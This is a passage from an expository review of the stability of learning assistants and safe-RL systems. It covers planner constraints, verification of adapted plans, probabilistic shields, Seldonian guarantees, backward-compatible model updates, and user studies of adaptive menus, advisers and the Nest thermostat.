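The constraints removed 1,180 states, or 43% of the total. They also reduced planning time by 28% in the original model and by 53% in the largest model, which had 4,400 states. These times include propagating the constraints, so the smaller search saved more time than propagation took.

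With an average of 2.476 actions available in each of 1,580 states, the planner could still choose from up to about 10⁶²² policies. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so an individual user's agent would usually have had even more policies to choose from than the merged version in the test.

Constraints limit an agent's behaviour but don't make it stable. If a user forbids noon meetings, her assistant can still ask before moving a 10:00 meeting one week and move it without asking the next, because both actions satisfy her rule. To make sure it always asks, she would have to require it, and she would need further rules for her other habits. A rule fixes what the agent does in a given state only if it permits a single action there.

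The builders' stated purpose for the constraints also changed. In 2002, Scerri and colleagues presented them as a way for users to convey what they knew about themselves and to obtain guarantees. The 2008 retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues presented them as the answer to disconcerting changes in learned behaviour. These purposes can conflict. A user who tells her agent that she always answers in her office is correcting its model, which should improve its decisions, but if she insists on a familiar question, she may be asking for a worse decision by the agent's own calculation.

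The test better supports the earlier purpose, because it shows that user constraints can remove much of the search and speed up planning. Scerri and colleagues didn't measure how many learned changes the constraints prevented or how much they reduced reward. A designer would need both figures to judge constraints as a remedy for surprise.

### Checking again after every change

Some systems revise their plans as well as the probabilities those plans are based on. Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, wanted agents that could adapt, remain predictable and respond quickly. Their plans are finite-state automata, which are limited sets of states with rules for moving between them. An evolutionary learning method makes small changes to these plans during use.

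A verification program proves that the original plan satisfies the constraints and checks the plan again after every change. If the new plan breaks a constraint, the system repairs the plan. Repeating the full verification is slow, so Gordon proved that certain kinds of change always preserve certain classes of constraint and need no further check. For other changes, she developed faster incremental checks.

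Some changes can be shown in advance to preserve a constraint. Deleting an optional move from a plan can't create a new route to a forbidden state, although it may cut the only route to a required one. Similarly, if an update to a Markov decision process leaves the same set of transitions possible, the planner can keep its list of forbidden actions. If a transition appears or disappears, the planner has to propagate the constraints again. An assistant could use this as a quick test of which updates need checking.

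*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) uses tests instead of proofs. Its controllers consist of symbolic rules, and a diagnosed failure leads to a predefined repair that adds, deletes or reprioritizes a rule. The procedure then tests the repaired controller on simulations it did not use for the diagnosis.

In a simplified inventory problem, removing a smoothing rule made order sizes volatile, and a single edit repaired this. No single edit could repair failures caused by a lack of resources. The procedure also rejected some partial repairs because they broke other limits. Rejecting these helps people who rely on the old controller, since it stops a fix in one place from causing damage elsewhere. But passing a set of simulations gives weaker assurance than Gordon's proofs, which cover every run of the plan as modelled.

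Neither approach alone protects a user's habits. Gordon's agents are predictable in that they always satisfy the stated constraints, but a new plan may still differ from the old one in many states. Regulators who limit updates to deployed products also find it hard to state in advance what must stay the same.

### Shields that permit some risk

A planner that rules out any possibility of harm may have nothing useful left to do. If every room booking has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping to noon, a strict lunch rule blocks every booking. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns which actions bring reward by trying them, researchers often use a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions and leaves the rest to the learner. Brorholt and colleagues note that shields with unconditional guarantees are often too conservative, and they use a probabilistic shield instead:

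permitted actions in s = all a with P_safe(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ

P_safe(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of staying in safe states for a set number of steps after taking action a, and θ is the accepted risk. If no action meets the standard, the shield permits actions whose P_safe is within κ of the highest value. This avoids the problem with the true-or-false flag, which treats a 0.1% risk and a 90% risk the same.

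The shield accounts only for future risk, so it doesn't limit the total risk over a long period. An assistant that takes an independent 2% risk on each of 50 occasions has a 64% chance of at least one violation. A user who thinks "at most 2%" applies to the whole year will greatly underestimate the risk.

Accepting some risk also brings back a threshold that the estimate can cross as the system learns. With θ at 0.01, an estimate of 0.02 blocks the delay to 11:45, but an estimate of 0.005 permits it. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield as the learner collects data, so the permitted actions can change during use.

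Giving each probability an interval instead of a single value reduces the danger of acting on a poor estimate. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it. The robust shield is safer, but it may block the actions that would narrow the interval, just as an assistant can't learn about questions it no longer asks.

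The choice of statistical method has a large effect on how long this lasts. One way to construct the intervals uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. For an upper limit with confidence 1 − δ, it allows for an error of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

after n trials. With 40 delays, no overruns and 95% confidence, the upper limit is 0.19. It takes about 15,000 delays without an overrun to bring the limit down to 0.01. An exact calculation for this case gives an upper limit of 0.07 after 40 delays and reaches 0.01 after 299. At one delay a week, the exact method would release the action after nearly six years, and Hoeffding's inequality after almost three centuries.

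Here is how different rules treat the delay to 11:45 on the same evidence, with θ set to 0.01 and the upper limit calculated exactly.

| Rule | 1 overrun in 50 | 1 overrun in 200 | 0 overruns in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid any possible violation, raw frequency | blocks | blocks | permits |
| Forbid any possible violation, smoothed estimate | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Shield with raw frequency | blocks | permits | permits |
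| Shield with 95% upper limit | blocks | blocks | blocks |

The smoothed prohibition and the shield with an upper limit agree on all this evidence, but after 299 delays without an overrun, the shield permits the action, while the prohibition blocks it for as long as the designer considers an overrun possible. The user who wants a guarantee should prefer the prohibition. If she only wants noon meetings to be rare, the shield will eventually give her assistant more freedom, but she will have to learn one more change in its behavior.

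*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also avoids relying on single estimates, because their statistical errors compromise a shield's guarantee. Its method collects data beforehand and uses it to build a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence. The shield then restricts the learner to policies that are safe for this set. The method needs accurate information only about transitions that affect safety, so it requires less data than building a complete model would. Because data collection comes first, the limits can stay fixed while the learner improves within them. Users should find these limits easier to learn than ones that change with each batch of data.

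Other systems learn the structure of the safety model as well as its probabilities. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes methods that construct an approximate model while the policy is still training. According to the paper, combining such methods with its shields could provide provable safety if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed. Such a guarantee is hard to obtain outside a simulation. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same and only the estimates change. If the room becomes busier in the autumn, an interval based on spring data may exclude the new risk, however many observations went into it.

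### Guarantees about the learning algorithm

A further approach places the guarantee on the algorithm that produces each update. The UMass project *Safe and Fair Machine Learning* works on algorithms that let the user define undesirable behaviour and then guarantee with high probability not to produce it. Researchers call algorithms of this type Seldonian, after a character in Asimov's *Foundation* stories. The guarantee has the form

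Pr( g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Algorithm A uses data D to produce a solution, A(D), and the measure g is above zero when that solution behaves unacceptably. A common design chooses a candidate solution with part of D and tests it on the rest. If the test doesn't give enough confidence that g is at or below zero, the algorithm reports that it has found no solution. An assistant could then keep its old policy, so weak evidence wouldn't change it.

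The parameters θ and δ limit different probabilities. A shield with θ at 0.05 allows up to a 5% chance of harm within its time limit, whereas a Seldonian algorithm with δ at 0.05 allows up to a 5% chance of producing an unacceptable solution because of misleading data. That solution might then cause harm every day until somebody replaces it.

Repeated updates weaken the guarantee. If each monthly update has an independent 5% chance of being unacceptable, the chance of at least one unacceptable update in a year is 46%. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the designer has to set δ at about 0.4% for each update, which requires more data or leads to more months without a change.

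The user defines what counts as undesirable behaviour, so she could include change itself. She might rule out any update that alters the assistant's action in more than 2% of the situations she meets. This limit would address stability more directly than a lunch rule does, but it would also block many useful updates unless it distinguished situations where she relies on the assistant's action from those where she hardly notices it.

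### The case against fixed rules

Any constraint that changes the policy lowers the expected reward the planner calculates, and the size of this loss can change while the constraint stays fixed. In the ask-or-act example, requiring the assistant to always ask loses little reward while the user's response probability is just below the threshold, but much more if she later stops answering. A planner can calculate the loss by solving the MDP with and without the constraint.

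That calculation is a partial reply. The assistant could keep to the rule and tell the user when the estimated loss of reward from doing so passes a set level. She could then decide whether to drop the rule, so the policy would change only with her consent. But the estimate is only as accurate as the model, and it omits anything missing from the reward function, including whatever made her want the rule. She may reasonably ignore the calculation if the rule is against deleting the only copy of a file.

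Rules also become outdated. If the nursery moves its pick-up time to 1 p.m., the old constraint blocks noon for no reason and leaves 1 p.m. unprotected. The assistant can't learn this from experience because it never tries a noon meeting. An expiry date would at least prompt the user to review the rule.

A system can also learn its constraints. Rebguns, Green and colleagues use a Bayesian method in *Inferring and Applying Safety Constraints to Guide an Ensemble of Planners* to learn flexible safety constraints for planners that keep aircraft apart. When a plan violates a constraint, the system assigns degrees of blame and passes them to the planners. Learned constraints can follow changing conditions, but users then can't rely on them to stay fixed while everything else changes.

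The roboticists Murphy and Woods (2009) argue more broadly in *Beyond Asimov* that Asimov's laws work well in stories but neglect the responsibility of the people who design, commission and operate robots. Their argument applies to the proofs for MDPs, which depend on people's decisions about which next states are possible, which features the states record and how the estimator treats an event that has never happened. If a forbidden meeting takes place, the fault usually lies in one of these decisions and not in the algorithm.

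Fixed constraints make most sense for outcomes that the user can name in advance and would reject however large the plausible gain. A lunch hour is easy to name, but it is much harder to write a rule for a habit such as leaving her desk late because the assistant always asks first. She may not realise that she depends on the question until an update removes it.

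## Experiments with people: what changed behaviour costs them

A user who has never noticed that she relies on a question can't tell the designer what losing it would mean to her. The break-even rule uses that loss as a number, c, and the values of c so far were invented. Experiments can measure parts of the loss, such as lost time, mistakes and frustration. None of the experiments below used a planner that re-estimated its transition probabilities. Some of the systems learned from counts or feedback during use and others followed a script, so some results apply to online updating more than others.

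### Menus that reorder themselves

Office software was an early test case because a program can easily count which commands a person picks and move the popular ones to the top. Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, had 63 people complete 24 tasks with a menu-driven program. The menu kept a fixed order for 12 tasks and moved the most frequently selected items to the top for the other 12. In the first set of tasks, people using the moving menu were significantly slower than people using the fixed one. In the second set, the type of menu made no difference to speed. Even so, 81% of participants preferred the fixed menu.

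The program did update from its users' selections, although it did no planning. Twelve tasks give it few selections to count, so a handful can easily rearrange the items. People were also still learning the program during the first set, when they gain most from items staying in place.

An earlier experiment by Greenberg and Witten had the opposite result. People looked up names in a telephone directory faster with a menu that shortened the path to frequently used names than with a fixed one. Gajos and Weld (2008) complain that research on adaptive interfaces sometimes reported such contradictions without analysing their causes. One plausible reason is that a shorter path saves a lot of searching in a long directory, whereas people can scan a short menu quickly if they know its order.

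Findlater and McGrenere (2004), in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested a gentler form of change. They used split menus, which put four items above a dividing line and leave the rest in their usual order. For the static version, the researchers worked out in advance which four items the participant would need most for the task. The adaptive version started with the same four and replaced them according to use. In the adaptable version, the space above the line started empty and the participant could choose which items to put there.

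The adaptive menu reserved two places above the line for frequently used items and two for recently used ones. Whenever a participant picked an item from below the line, the program moved it above as a recent item. To make room, it dropped either the less recently used of the two recent items or the less used of the two frequent items, whichever had the lower count. Every selection from below the line therefore changed the menu, however small the difference between the counts.

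The 27 participants were undergraduates. With each menu, they made the same 200 selections twice, following prompts on the screen, and the fastest third earned an extra $10. The selections came from a log of an administrative assistant's work in Microsoft Word, but the researchers renamed the commands so that nobody could rely on knowing Word. For example, "New" in the File menu became "Paris" in a menu of cities. Participants could customise the adaptable menu only in the break between the two rounds. The average times, in seconds, were as follows.

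| Menu | First round | Second round | Second round, the 22 people who customised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 | 307 | 302 |
| Adaptable | 411 | 319 | 301 |
| Adaptive | 354 | 332 | 327 |

In the second round, the adaptive menu was about 8% slower than the static one, and the difference was significant whichever menu people used first. Menu type had a large effect on speed, with a partial eta-squared of 0.34 (the usual threshold for a large effect is 0.14). People made about seven errors a round with every menu.

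This was a hard test for the adaptive menu because it started with the ideal items and had little left to learn. In the log that supplied the task, the four most used commands in each menu account for 91% of all selections, which leaves 9%, or about 17 selections in 200, for an adaptive menu to improve on. If the adaptive menu also missed about 17 times, it changed about 17 times in a round, and the extra 25 seconds come to about 1.5 seconds per change. This is a very rough estimate of c, but it is based on measurement. It applies to a command that has moved a few centimetres, and a user who misses a meeting loses far more.

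A real designer doesn't know the ideal four items in advance. In the first round, the adaptable menu was still an ordinary Word menu with nothing above the line, and people took 411 seconds with it, compared with 354 with the adaptive menu. This comparison favoured the adaptive menu, because the researchers had chosen its first four items. Even so, the adaptive menu was slower than the best possible fixed menu and faster than an unhelpful one. This fits the wheelchair experiments, where learning helped most when the designer's first guess was poor.

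### Letting the user make the change

Overall, 15 of the 27 participants preferred the adaptable menu, eight the adaptive one and four the static one. Fifteen found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and six commented on its inconsistency, while only one found the adaptable menu the most frustrating. Sixteen thought they had worked fastest with the adaptable menu, although it was never significantly faster than the static one. Findlater and McGrenere had no concrete explanation for this, but suggested that control over the menus can improve both satisfaction and perceived performance.

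Control also takes time, and participants spent an average of 142 seconds on customisation. Those who customised then finished the second round 26 seconds faster with their own menu than with the adaptive one, so at that rate they would need more than five rounds to recover the time. A round corresponds to roughly four weeks of the administrative assistant's work, so she would need about five months. Customising recovers the time much sooner when the alternative is an ordinary static menu. Between the two rounds, the customisers' time fell by 102 seconds with their own menu but by only 22 seconds with the static one, where only practice could explain the gain. At a difference of 80 seconds per round, they would recover the time in under two rounds.

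Three participants did not customise at all, and two more moved items in only one of the three menus, mostly items they never needed. Four of these five had the adaptable menu first, before they had seen what a well-arranged menu looked like. *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004), a University of British Columbia thesis, describes a follow-up study of whether using other menus first makes people more willing to customise. The study had low statistical power and found no significant effect, only a possible trend in favour of exposure to an adaptive menu.

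For the meeting assistant, this suggests letting the system recommend a change and the user decide, a compromise that Findlater and McGrenere also propose for menus. The assistant would do the counting, which users are bad at, and would never change the policy without the user's approval.

### Accuracy against predictability

An adaptive menu may put useful items nearer, but the user knows less well where they are. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied these two effects separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They gave 23 experienced computer users, aged 21 to 44, a modified version of Word. Participants saw a picture of a button and had to find and click that button. It was always in its normal place in the menus. Sometimes there was also a copy on an extra toolbar at the top right, which held eight buttons and replaced at most one of them after each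 click.

Accuracy, the share of the time that the toolbar contained the button a participant needed, was either 50% or 70%. In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable conditions, its contents changed at random, to imitate the worst case of a learning algorithm that users cannot understand. Each participant made 60 clicks in each of the four combinations of accuracy and predictability. The table gives averages, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

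| Measure | Accuracy raised from 50% to 70% | Random toolbar replaced by predictable one |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the set, in seconds | 197 to 177, significant | 186 to 188, not significant |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the right button | 71% to 86%, significant | 79% to 78%, not significant |
| Felt in control | 3.80 to 4.66, significant | 3.73 to 4.73, significant |
| Found it frustrating | 3.86 to 2.64, significant | 3.39 to 3.11, not significant |
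| Knew when the toolbar would help | 2.60 to 3.44, not significant | 2.30 to 3.74, significant |
| Felt more efficient | 2.89 to 4.27, significant | 3.27 to 3.89, not significant |

Only accuracy affected speed and use. When Gajos and colleagues combined the satisfaction ratings, accuracy and predictability both raised satisfaction, but accuracy had the larger effect, which the researchers had not expected. People finished in 176 seconds with the random toolbar at 70% accuracy, compared with 199 seconds with the predictable one at 50%. They also found the random toolbar more useful and less frustrating.

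Predictability seemed to help people direct their attention. The researchers tracked the eyes of 16 participants during extra tasks. People looked at the predictable toolbar without finding what they needed 34% of the time, compared with 41% for the random one. Someone who always checked the toolbar first would fail 40% of the time on average, so people using the predictable toolbar had partly learned when not to check it. The sample was small, and the benefit was too small to show in the total times.

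This is the best evidence here that people will accept behaviour they can't predict if it is useful enough. But a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy is very large. If time saved is proportional to accuracy, an update that gains 2 points would save about 2 seconds in a three-minute set. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between a gain that small and a full point on the scale for feeling in control. Gajos and colleagues say the point at which a gain in accuracy outweighs a loss of predictability is still to be found.

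The system did not estimate any probabilities either. The researchers fixed the sequence of target buttons and the contents of the random toolbar in advance to produce the accuracy they wanted. Each set lasted five minutes at most, so users had no old habits for a change to disrupt. The normal buttons stayed in place, so a user who found the toolbar unhelpful lost only the time it took to glance at it, whereas someone whose meeting has been moved without warning has no such fallback.

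### Replacing an adviser that people have learned to trust

Habits matter more when people use a system's advice to make decisions. A doctor may learn that a program reliably predicts which elderly patients will return to hospital, and stop double-checking its advice about them. If a developer then installs a version that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes about elderly patients, her habit becomes dangerous. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem for classifiers, which are programs that assign each case to a category.

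*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of the research, describes a game in which a worker and an AI adviser named Marvin inspect objects on an assembly line. Marvin labels each object as defective or not. The worker can accept the label, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or have the answer computed perfectly, which earns nothing. The true labels are random, so workers can't become experts on the objects, but they can learn when Marvin makes mistakes, for example on objects that are both blue and square.

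An update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% on the first 75 objects to 85% on the next 75. Three groups of workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, each got a different kind of update. In one group, Marvin's mistakes still fitted the same description as before. In another, they were limited to part of that description, such as small blue squares. In the third, which got an incompatible update, Marvin started to make mistakes on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Workers scored higher after a compatible update. After the incompatible one, their scores dropped and then stabilised. They scored lower than workers whose adviser stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern of mistakes.

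The payments explain why the more accurate adviser could do harm. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong accepts the other 80% of labels and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. After the update raises Marvin's accuracy to 85%, she can earn 3.4 cents. The update is therefore worth at most 0.2 cents per object, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting a single wrong label loses her 16 cents.

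The loss can be much larger if she doesn't notice the change. Suppose all the new mistakes fall on objects where she trusts Marvin. She still pays for certainty on the old 20%, where she no longer needs it, and accepts Marvin's answers on the other 80%. Those answers are right for 65% of all objects and wrong for 15%, so her average falls from 3.2 cents per object to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

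With these payments, an incompatible update had almost no chance of succeeding within the game. Recovering from each mistake made while relearning takes 80 more objects, so someone who made five mistakes and then worked with Marvin for several thousand objects would end up ahead. The experiment shows that a better adviser can temporarily make a team worse, but how long this lasts depends on the stakes and on how long people keep the system. The workshop paper plots scores over time but does not report the number of workers or a standard effect size, so it is hard to judge how precise the result is.

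The researchers simulated an update by replacing one scripted pattern of mistakes with another. Marvin itself learned nothing, so the experiment tested only how an update affects people. The patterns involved two or three visible features, and Bansal and colleagues found that people learn such patterns more easily when they have fewer features and no randomness. The mistakes of a large language model in use in 2026 can rarely be described so briefly, so its users may take longer to relearn them.

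### Compatibility and the penalty for new errors

Compatibility is the degree to which an updated system is still right where users had learned to rely on the old one. Developers seldom know what each user relies on, so Bansal and colleagues measure it over all the cases that the old system got right:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old meeting assistant handled 80 of 100 meetings correctly. The new one handles 85 correctly, including 70 of those 80, so its compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. It corrects 15 of the old assistant's mistakes and makes 10 new ones.

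The score ignores changes that correct a mistake, so it does not measure stability. Those 15 corrections also change the system's behaviour, and a user may have built habits around the old mistakes. If she comes to meetings early because her assistant postpones them too readily, an update that fixes this counts as perfectly compatible, even though she still has to unlearn the habit.

An average can also hide a serious failure in one group. In the hospital example, which Bansal and colleagues use as an illustration, accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. Even if every remaining mistake is new, the score is still high, at 93/95, or 0.98. But if all those mistakes concern elderly patients, and one patient in ten is elderly, the program is now wrong for about 20% of elderly patients, the group for whom the doctor trusts it most.

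To test how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained one classifier on 200 examples and then another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They used three sets of records and two kinds of model, logistic regression and a small neural network. Performance in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

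| Model | Prediction | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit default | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

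Every new classifier performed better than the old one, yet got between 24% and 60% of the old one's correct cases wrong. These classifiers did learn from data, but no people took part in this half of the study. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also a far bigger revision than two more silences in a tally of 19, so the scores probably overstate the effect of a typical online update.

The remedy is to change what the training process minimises. Training normally reduces a loss L, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a further penalty, which they call dissonance:

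total loss = L(new model) + λ · D

D = L(new model) if the old model was right about this case, and 0 otherwise

Each case that the old model got right effectively counts 1 + λ times, and every other case counts once. If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7, for example, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. With λ at 2, the loss is 1.07 if the old model was right and still 0.36 if it was wrong. A larger λ therefore shifts training towards avoiding new mistakes and away from correcting old ones.

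The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old model's probabilities, either for every case or only where the old model was right. Both alternatives performed worse on all three sets of records. The old model was trained on only 200 examples, and its probabilities were not worth copying even where its answers were correct.

As λ rises from zero, the penalty removes some of the new mistakes and improves compatibility with almost no loss of performance. The loss becomes much steeper towards full compatibility. Keeping the old classifier gives a perfect compatibility score of 1, so a developer never needs to give up more performance than that choice would. In the table, it would reduce performance by between 0.04 and 0.14.

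### Fitting the penalty to one user

A doctor who sees only elderly patients doesn't care whether an update is compatible for children. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, developed the method further by giving extra weight to the cases that one user meets. Their training loss has four parts:

(1 − λ)(w₁ · everyone's cases + w₂ · this user's cases) + λ(w₃ · everyone's cases that the old model got right + w₄ · this user's cases that the old model got right)

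Setting w₁ and w₃ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the general penalty, which is the baseline. The researchers tried eight other combinations of zeros and ones, then chose the best for each user on data they had set aside. Each value of λ gives one level of compatibility and one level of accuracy, and these points form a curve. The researchers measured success by the area under that curve, so a gain means a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, not an equal increase in correct answers.

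Two of the tests involved predicting whether students would answer questions correctly in the online learning systems ASSISTments and EdNet. The best combination gave an average gain of about 23% in ASSISTments and 21% in EdNet, but a few large gains pull the average up, such as the 307% improvement in one ASSISTments student's curve. Among the ten students tested in each system, the median gain was about 10% in ASSISTments and 4% in EdNet, and the results for three students in each were worse than with the general penalty. Two further tests used models personalised for groups instead of individuals, such as husbands or unmarried people in census data, and had smaller average gains of 13% and 5%.

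Using only a student's own history was riskier. It improved one curve by 318% but worsened another, for a student with 193 recorded answers, by 156%. An area can't shrink by more than 100%, so these percentages evidently measure something narrower than the whole area, and they don't translate into points of accuracy.

Personalisation tended to help most when a student's record differed strongly from everyone else's. Martinez and colleagues also think that personalisation requires a minimum length of history, which varies with the task. The ASSISTments students had between 508 and 807 recorded answers. At one meeting a week, an assistant would need about ten years to collect 508 decisions. The method assumes that people's future cases will resemble their past ones, which fails for a user who changes jobs.

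The researchers trained real models on stored data, but nobody used the updated versions. The models predicted the students' answers, and the students did not rely on those predictions for anything. The results therefore measure how well a penalty can protect a person's usual cases, but not whether she would notice or value the protection. Testing that would require an experiment like the one with Marvin, run with a personalised update.

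### An adviser that displays its own estimate

Developers can protect users by training a system to avoid new mistakes or by telling users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt that explanations will always be practical, because developers may update too often and the changes may be too irregular to summarise. That worry is fair for a classifier with thousands of cases, but it applies less to the meeting assistant, whose change can be described in one sentence. The researchers also suggest that a system could display its confidence, though classifiers' confidence scores are often unreliable.

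Gustafsson (2004), in *Making Agents Less Annoying*, tested an adviser that learned from its user and displayed what it had learned. Sixteen people, aged 21 to 31, each played the board game Othello twice against a computer, in their own home or the experimenter's, with a cartoon agent that pointed to suggested moves. In one game the agent made a suggestion every turn. In the other, it had a chance q of making a suggestion, which started high and then changed according to the player's response:

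if the player follows the suggestion, q rises by 0.3 · (1 − q)

if the player ignores it, q falls by 0.3 · q

If q was 0.5, it rose to 0.65 when the player followed a suggestion and fell to 0.35 when she ignored one. The agent grew and moved down the screen as q rose, and shrank and moved up as q fell. The player could also drag the agent to the position she wanted.

Of the systems people used in these experiments, this one is closest to the meeting assistant's kind of online updating. The rule makes q a running estimate of the probability that the player will take the advice, with the most recent response always counting for 30%. The agent uses q directly as its policy. There is no threshold, so its behaviour shifts gradually, but q never settles. For a player who follows half of the suggestions, q will typically be about 0.2 away from 0.5 after each response, however long she plays. Three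 ignored suggestions in a row reduce q from 1 to 0.34.

Players rated each version on a five-point scale.

| Question | Always advises | Learns how often to advise | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent adapt to you? | 1.81 | 3.94 | yes |
| Was it distracting? | 2.38 | 1.75 | yes |
| How good was the interaction? | 2.88 | 3.38 | no |
| Overall impression | 3.31 | 3.69 | no |
| Did it behave predictably? | 3.06 | 2.94 | no test reported |

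The fall in distraction is fairly large, at about 0.7 of the standard deviation of the players' individual differences, but it came mainly from the women, whose average fell from 3.0 to 2.1. Most of the men had not found either version distracting. The learning agent scored almost the same on predictability as one that spoke every turn, even though nobody could know whether it would speak next. Gustafsson warns that some players may have taken the question to be about the moves the agent suggested. The display may also have given people the information they needed, since a small agent at the top of the screen indicated that they should expect little advice, even if it didn't show whether the agent would speak on the next turn.

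The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two versions differed in too many ways. The learning agent spoke less often, which could make it less distracting even without learning. It displayed its estimate, and the player could override it. The written instructions also told players that it would adapt to them, which probably raised its score for adapting. The players knew the experimenter and might have been polite, and each had only one game with each version. They also had reason to ignore the advice, since only two beat the computer.

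We would learn more from an experiment with four versions of the agent. The first could learn and display its estimate, the second could learn without displaying it, the third could display a rate the player set by hand, and the fourth could speak at random at the same average rate as the first. If players found the first agent no more predictable than the second, the display would not be worth the space on the screen.

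## Observation of systems in use: what happens when they change

People can use a thermostat for years and form habits around it, while someone who plays two board games with an adviser has little time to do so. The Nest went on sale in October 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It cost $249, compared with $30 to $40 for an ordinary programmable thermostat. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

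Two of the thermostat's features depended on observation. Auto-Schedule built a temperature schedule from about a week of the residents' adjustments and revised it as they made more. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature after the motion sensor had detected nobody for about two hours. The manufacturer gave no details of the algorithm, so it is unclear whether the thermostat estimated probabilities or planned with them. But its behaviour changed in response to use, and the residents had to work out how it was changing.

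### What the residents could not foretell

One resident wrote in his diary that he couldn't tell whether the thermostat had finished learning. Another didn't know how many adjustments it needed, whether hourly changes would disrupt its learning, or how it would combine adjustments from three people. They could look up the current schedule on their phones, but they couldn't predict how their next adjustment would change it.

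A third resident was happy with his Nest in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. He had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who had come to stay. The thermostat then repeated the lower setting every day, because it could not distinguish a favour to a guest from a lasting preference. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the interviewers. He blamed the learning, but the thermostat controlled his heating in February and his air conditioning in August, so the learning was not the only change.

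Yang and Newman list nine participants who thought the thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and eight who thought the learning worked badly. Many of the nine kept regular hours or liked a constant temperature. In such households, new data mostly repeat old data, so the schedule hardly changes. People who adjusted the temperature to suit the day tended to have more trouble.

### Workarounds

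Residents changed their behaviour to control what the thermostat learned. One adjusted it constantly in his first week because it was fun, and found that the resulting timetable was "all over the map". He erased it, started again and limited himself to three adjustments a day. Another set the timetable by hand so that the thermostat wouldn't learn from his family, who he thought chose wasteful temperatures.

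A man who worked at home noticed one afternoon that the room had reached about 80°F because his thermostat's Auto-Away feature had registered the house as empty. He turned it off, but still walked past the sensor once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He left Auto-Away off anyway because he expected it to fail again.

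These workarounds affect the data, as did the early arrivals among the Electric Elves users. If a man allows himself only three adjustments a day, those adjustments reflect his theory of how the thermostat works as well as his comfort. Such theories could also be wrong. One resident thought Auto-Away had stopped working because he had corrected it too often, and only months later concluded that the thermostat was poorly placed to detect people.

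Most participants were still satisfied with the Nest overall, mainly because of its design and the remote control. They usually kept the learning on as long as it didn't drastically change settings they had entered. The benefits of the learning are less clear. Many participants couldn't say whether they had saved energy, and in four of the ten diary households Auto-Away failed to turn on while everyone was out.

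These households were unusual in that the main user was a man in 18 of the 19, and many of the participants wrote or designed software. People with less technical knowledge might have found the thermostat even harder to understand, but they might also have adjusted it less and got a steadier timetable.

Yang and Newman suggest letting people flag an adjustment as an exception so that the system doesn't learn from it. This would have solved the problem of the daughter's visit. But people would have to know at the time that an adjustment is exceptional, and Yang and Newman doubt that they always would.

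### A toothbrushing trial with weekly updates

Clinical trials allow closer observation because researchers register the algorithm in advance and log what it does. Oralytics is an app that works with an electric toothbrush and encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. Twice a day, a reinforcement-learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 participants between September 2023 and July 2024. Each took part for 70 days, so the algorithm made 140 decisions per person.

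The algorithm estimated the advantage of a prompt, meaning how much more reward it could expect from sending one than from staying silent. The reward was based on seconds of good brushing, with a correction for the effect of a prompt on later behaviour. That correction stood in for the planning that a Markov decision process would do, so the algorithm learned expected rewards and not transition probabilities. Its formula was

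advantage = β₀ + β₁ · (evening) + β₂ · (recent brushing) + β₃ · (recent prompts) + β₄ · (opened the app yesterday)

Every Sunday morning, the algorithm re-estimated the weights β from the data of everyone in the trial, so one participant's prompts could change depending on how other participants had brushed their teeth. By contrast, the user of the meeting assistant could at least remember leaving two questions unanswered.

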